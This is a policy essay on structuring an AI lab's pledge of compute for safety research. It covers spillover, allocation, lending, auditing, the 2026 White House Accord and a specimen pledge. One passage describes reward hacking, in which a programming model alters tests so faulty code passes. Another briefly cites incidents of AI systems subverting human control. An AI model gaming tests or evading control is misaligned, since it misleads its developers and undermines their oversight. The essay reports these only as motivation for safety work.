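Monitoring may well prevent more harm this year than using the same compute for research would. However, it is part of operating today's models, and the compute it takes grows with their use whether or not anyone learns anything from it. The lab has strong reasons to monitor even without a pledge, so a pledge that counts monitoring may not require the lab to do more than it already would. A lab that wants credit for monitoring can report that compute separately.

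One way to tell routine operation from research is to ask whether the lab would still need the compute if it already knew the result. A lab that knew exactly how well a detector worked would still have to keep running it, but a lab that knew which of two detectors was better would have no reason to repeat an experiment comparing them. By this test, inventing a way to make models more honest is research, and applying it to every new product is routine operation.

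### Safety work that also improves the product

The same OpenAI article describes efforts to reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in training without achieving what its developers intended. A programming model might, for example, alter the tests so that a faulty program passes them. Training the model to stop doing this is an example of capability spillover, because it makes the model safer but also better at programming, an ability the lab can sell.

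Better record-keeping doesn't solve this problem because, as Gan points out, safety work can advance capabilities even when a regulator correctly observes how the lab divides its compute. The effect may be small. At the rate of spillover Gan assumes, raising safety's share from 5 to 14.8 percent with compute taken from serving customers speeds up capability research by only about 2 percent. If the compute comes from capability research instead, that research slows by 8 percent, compared with 10 percent without spillover.

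A pledge can reasonably cap work with spillover instead of excluding it or allowing it without limit. Excluding it would rule out some of the most useful research, since many of the failings that make a model dangerous also make it a worse product. But without a limit, the lab could choose only projects that benefit it commercially, which it might have done anyway. The lab could, for instance, allow at most a quarter of the pledged compute to go to projects whose results its product or capability teams plan to use. Researchers would state the expected uses before a project starts, and an auditor could check a year later which teams had used the results.

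### Who may draw on the compute and who may refuse it

If the lab promises compute to a named team, that team knows it is owed the compute and can complain if it doesn't get it. But the promise may lapse if the lab dissolves the team, as OpenAI did. If any team may draw on the compute, the promise survives a reorganisation, but managers can give the compute to whichever group proposes the least inconvenient research. The lab can combine these approaches by naming a team and stating in advance who will choose its successor. The head of safety research should decide which projects get compute, including projects by other teams or outside researchers.

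The lab will also want the right to refuse to run particular safety experiments. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected work case by case, and in mid-August a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. A safety team can't reasonably expect an exemption from such a pause, since its experiments may involve models it has deliberately trained to misbehave.

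A lab can fairly refuse compute for security or legal reasons, but not because of a product launch or a surge in customers, since a pledge should withstand those pressures. When it refuses, the lab should give its reasons in writing and still owe the compute. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new, more secure environments first, and a pledge could require the same order.

### Exchanging compute for hiring money

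A team with more compute than it can use may want to trade some of it for money to hire staff. With *r* = −1 and the growth rates and falling compute price assumed earlier, trading a quarter of its compute this way raises output by 6 percent in year 1, 22 percent in year 2 and 42 percent in year 3. This assumes the team can find good people to hire.

The exchange can also do harm, reducing year-3 output by 15 percent if the compute needed for each experiment triples every year. The safety team knows what its experiments need, so it should decide whether to make the exchange. A limit of about a quarter also makes it harder for managers to push the team into selling most of its compute.

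The lab has to set a price for exchanging compute for salaries. It could use the average price it pays its compute suppliers, which is hard to manipulate. The exchange should also last longer than a year, because people who take a job expect their salary to continue, whereas a quarter's compute is gone when the quarter ends.

### What happens to unused compute

The simplest rule is that unused compute expires at the end of each period, as many government budgets do. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, tested how this rule affects purchasing by US federal agencies. Spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. Information technology projects that agencies bought at the end of the year also had substantially lower quality ratings.

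An agency might sensibly hold money back for emergencies and spend what is left once the danger has passed, so late spending alone would not prove waste. The lower ratings are more worrying, because they suggest that some agencies bought whatever they could before the deadline. A safety team could use up its remaining compute much more easily, since it needs no supplier or contract, only a script that repeats last month's experiment with different random settings.

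Instead of letting unused compute expire, a lab can have the safety team lend it to other teams and get the same amount back later. Suppose a safety team is entitled to 10 units a quarter and has good uses for 6 in the first quarter and 16 in the second, when it plans a large experiment. If unused compute expires, the team does 16 units of useful work over the two quarters, and the other 4 units sit idle or go to needless reruns. If the team lends the 4 units and never gets them back, other teams can use them to serve customers, but the safety team still does only 16 units of useful work. If the lab returns the 4 units in the second quarter, the safety team does 20.

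Carrying a claim forward therefore works best as a loan on which the lab pays interest. If compute gets a third cheaper in a year, the lab can replace 4 borrowed units for what 2.7 units cost when it borrowed them. To return the same value in money, it would have to give back 6 units, which is an interest rate of about 10 percent a quarter.

Letting a safety team's claim to unused compute grow without limit is risky for both sides. A team that uses 6 of its 10 units every quarter would be owed 32 units after two years, even without interest, and the lab would be tempted to cancel the debt. Capping the claim at one year's entitlement would limit how much the lab can owe. The lab could convert anything above the cap into money for hiring, since a team that keeps leaving compute unused probably needs more people.

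None of this should apply to compute the lab failed to provide. Otherwise a lab could delay access, describe the result as low demand, and count the missing compute towards the cap. Managers should also not be able to cut the team's share because it lent some of its compute, since the team would then have good reason to waste spare compute instead of lending it.

### What labs can show now

Anthropic's figures show how hard it would currently be to audit such a pledge. Its estimate that safety gets 6 percent of research compute, which Gan cites, is based on best-effort labels for one week of 2026. One week is weak evidence for a quarter, let alone a year, because safety work may peak before a release and drop afterwards. Labelling errors matter even more. If staff had wrongly labelled 3 percent of all research compute as safety, the true safety share would be half the estimate, while capability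 research's share would rise only from 94 to 97 percent.

Anthropic plans its compute as a single total, so its stock-market filing can't provide the missing breakdown. An auditor would have to build one from the records of individual jobs. Gan notes that the filing also mentions delayed releases and limits on who could use new models at first, so that safety measures could keep up. Such delays can be a large sacrifice for a lab, but they use no compute, so a compute pledge gives no credit for them. Gan concludes that labs already give up some speed for safety but don't yet keep the accounts an audit would need.

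Outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information". The same seems true of safety compute.

Outside evaluators can get closer access, though. Globaia reports that METR, an independent evaluation organisation, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up AI development. It had internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. An evaluator with the same access could probably establish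 how much compute a safety team received, but would find it much harder to judge how much research the compute produced.

### What the White House Accord adds

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, single-page document with four layers of controls and audits. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, to stop the models from breaking into other systems, and to have an internal team check that these controls work.

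The third layer is an independent auditor or evaluator, who will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

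Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. It also sets aside no compute for safety research, as Gan points out, so a company could comply fully with all four layers without doing any such research.

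The six companies have already promised to monitor their models, so a compute pledge that counted monitoring would give them credit for the same promise twice. This is another reason to leave monitoring out of the pledge. The Accord could still make a pledge easier to enforce, because the signatories need an outside auditor and a board committee anyway. The auditor could also check the safety team's compute, and the committee could hear appeals when managers refuse the team compute.

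### What metrics and publication counts can reveal

Researchers have proposed metrics for tracking how far AI automates AI research and whether human oversight keeps up. They include the share of research spending that goes to capital such as compute, how researchers divide their time, and the number of incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. A lab could adapt some of them to check a pledge. The capital share of the safety budget would show whether a team was spending far more on compute than on people, or the reverse. Records of researchers' time could show whether an engineer with a new title was still doing the same work.

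Incident counts are less useful for this purpose. A lab that improves its monitoring will probably find more incidents even if its models are behaving better, and a lab that doesn't monitor its models will report none.

Anyone can count a lab's safety publications without the lab's help. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog post, sets out to do this and compare the results with a ranking common among people who work on AI safety, which puts Anthropic first, then Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines, and the Chinese developers Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba last. Outsiders can use the counts to check whether a lab publishes any safety research and whether its topics change over the years. If a lab claims a large safety programme but publishes no safety research for two years, they have good reason to ask why.

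The safety share of a lab's publications can differ greatly from the safety share of its research. Suppose a lab completes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects. It publishes 8 of the safety projects, because openness about safety is good for its reputation, but only 12 of the capability projects, because publishing the rest would help its rivals. Safety then makes up 40 percent of its publications but 10 percent of its projects. Publication counts also don't measure compute, since a theoretical paper that needed no chips counts as much as a frontier experiment.

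### Auditing a sample and publishing the results

An auditor with access to job records can do much better by sampling. The auditor picks chip-hours at random from those the lab has labelled as safety research and reads the plan for each project they belong to. Larger projects are more likely to be picked, so the auditor focuses on the projects that used the most compute. If 10 of 50 sampled chip-hours belong to projects that don't qualify, the best estimate is that 20 percent of the labelled compute doesn't count, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A sample of 200 would halve that margin.

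The auditor should also speak to the safety staff without their managers present. Job records list the experiments that ran, but may omit the ones researchers gave up on because they expected a refusal.

A lab that doesn't want rivals to know how much compute it has can give the totals to the auditor and publish only percentages and ratios. To be useful, the published figures should cover the share delivered, the proportion the team used, lent or exchanged, the number of safety researchers, and the number of refusals with the reasons for them. A single overall percentage would not show whether the team was too small or had lent a lot of compute that had not been returned.

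### A specimen pledge

Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute a year, gives 4 of them to safety research and has 30 safety researchers. The specimen raises these figures to 6 units and 45 people, which keeps compute per researcher the same. With *r* = −1 and equal weights, either increase alone would raise the team's output by 20 percent, and both together would raise it by 50 percent.

1. From 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2029, the lab will give safety research at least 6 percent of all the compute it uses each quarter, measured in H100 equivalents. It will allocate this compute by forecast and settle any difference in the following quarter. At current use, 6 percent is 1.5 units a quarter.
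2. The lab will employ at least 45 safety researchers by the end of 2027. After that, it will not let their share of its research staff fall.
3. Compute counts if it goes to a project whose written plan states a research question about making AI systems safe. This includes compute for AI agents working on the project. Monitoring, filtering, routine testing and the training of finished products do not count. Projects whose results product or capability teams plan to use may take up at most a quarter of the pledged compute.
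4. The head of safety research will decide who uses the compute. The lab may refuse or interrupt a project only for security or legal reasons. It will explain its decision in writing within five working days and will still owe the compute. If the lab dissolves the safety team, a committee of independent directors will name a successor within 30 days.
5. The safety team may exchange up to a quarter of its compute for salaries, at the average price the lab pays its suppliers. Each exchange will last until the pledge ends.
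6. The rest of the lab may borrow compute that the safety team does not need. It will return the compute at a month's notice, with 10 percent added for each quarter of the loan. If the balance exceeds one year's entitlement, the lab will pay the team for the excess in hiring money.
7. An independent auditor will examine the job records and a random sample of projects twice a year, and will interview safety staff in private. The lab will publish the auditor's findings, along with the share delivered, the compute used, lent and exchanged, the number of safety researchers, and all refusals.
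8. If the lab delivers less compute than it owes, it will announce the shortfall within 30 days and provide one and a half times the missing amount within two quarters.
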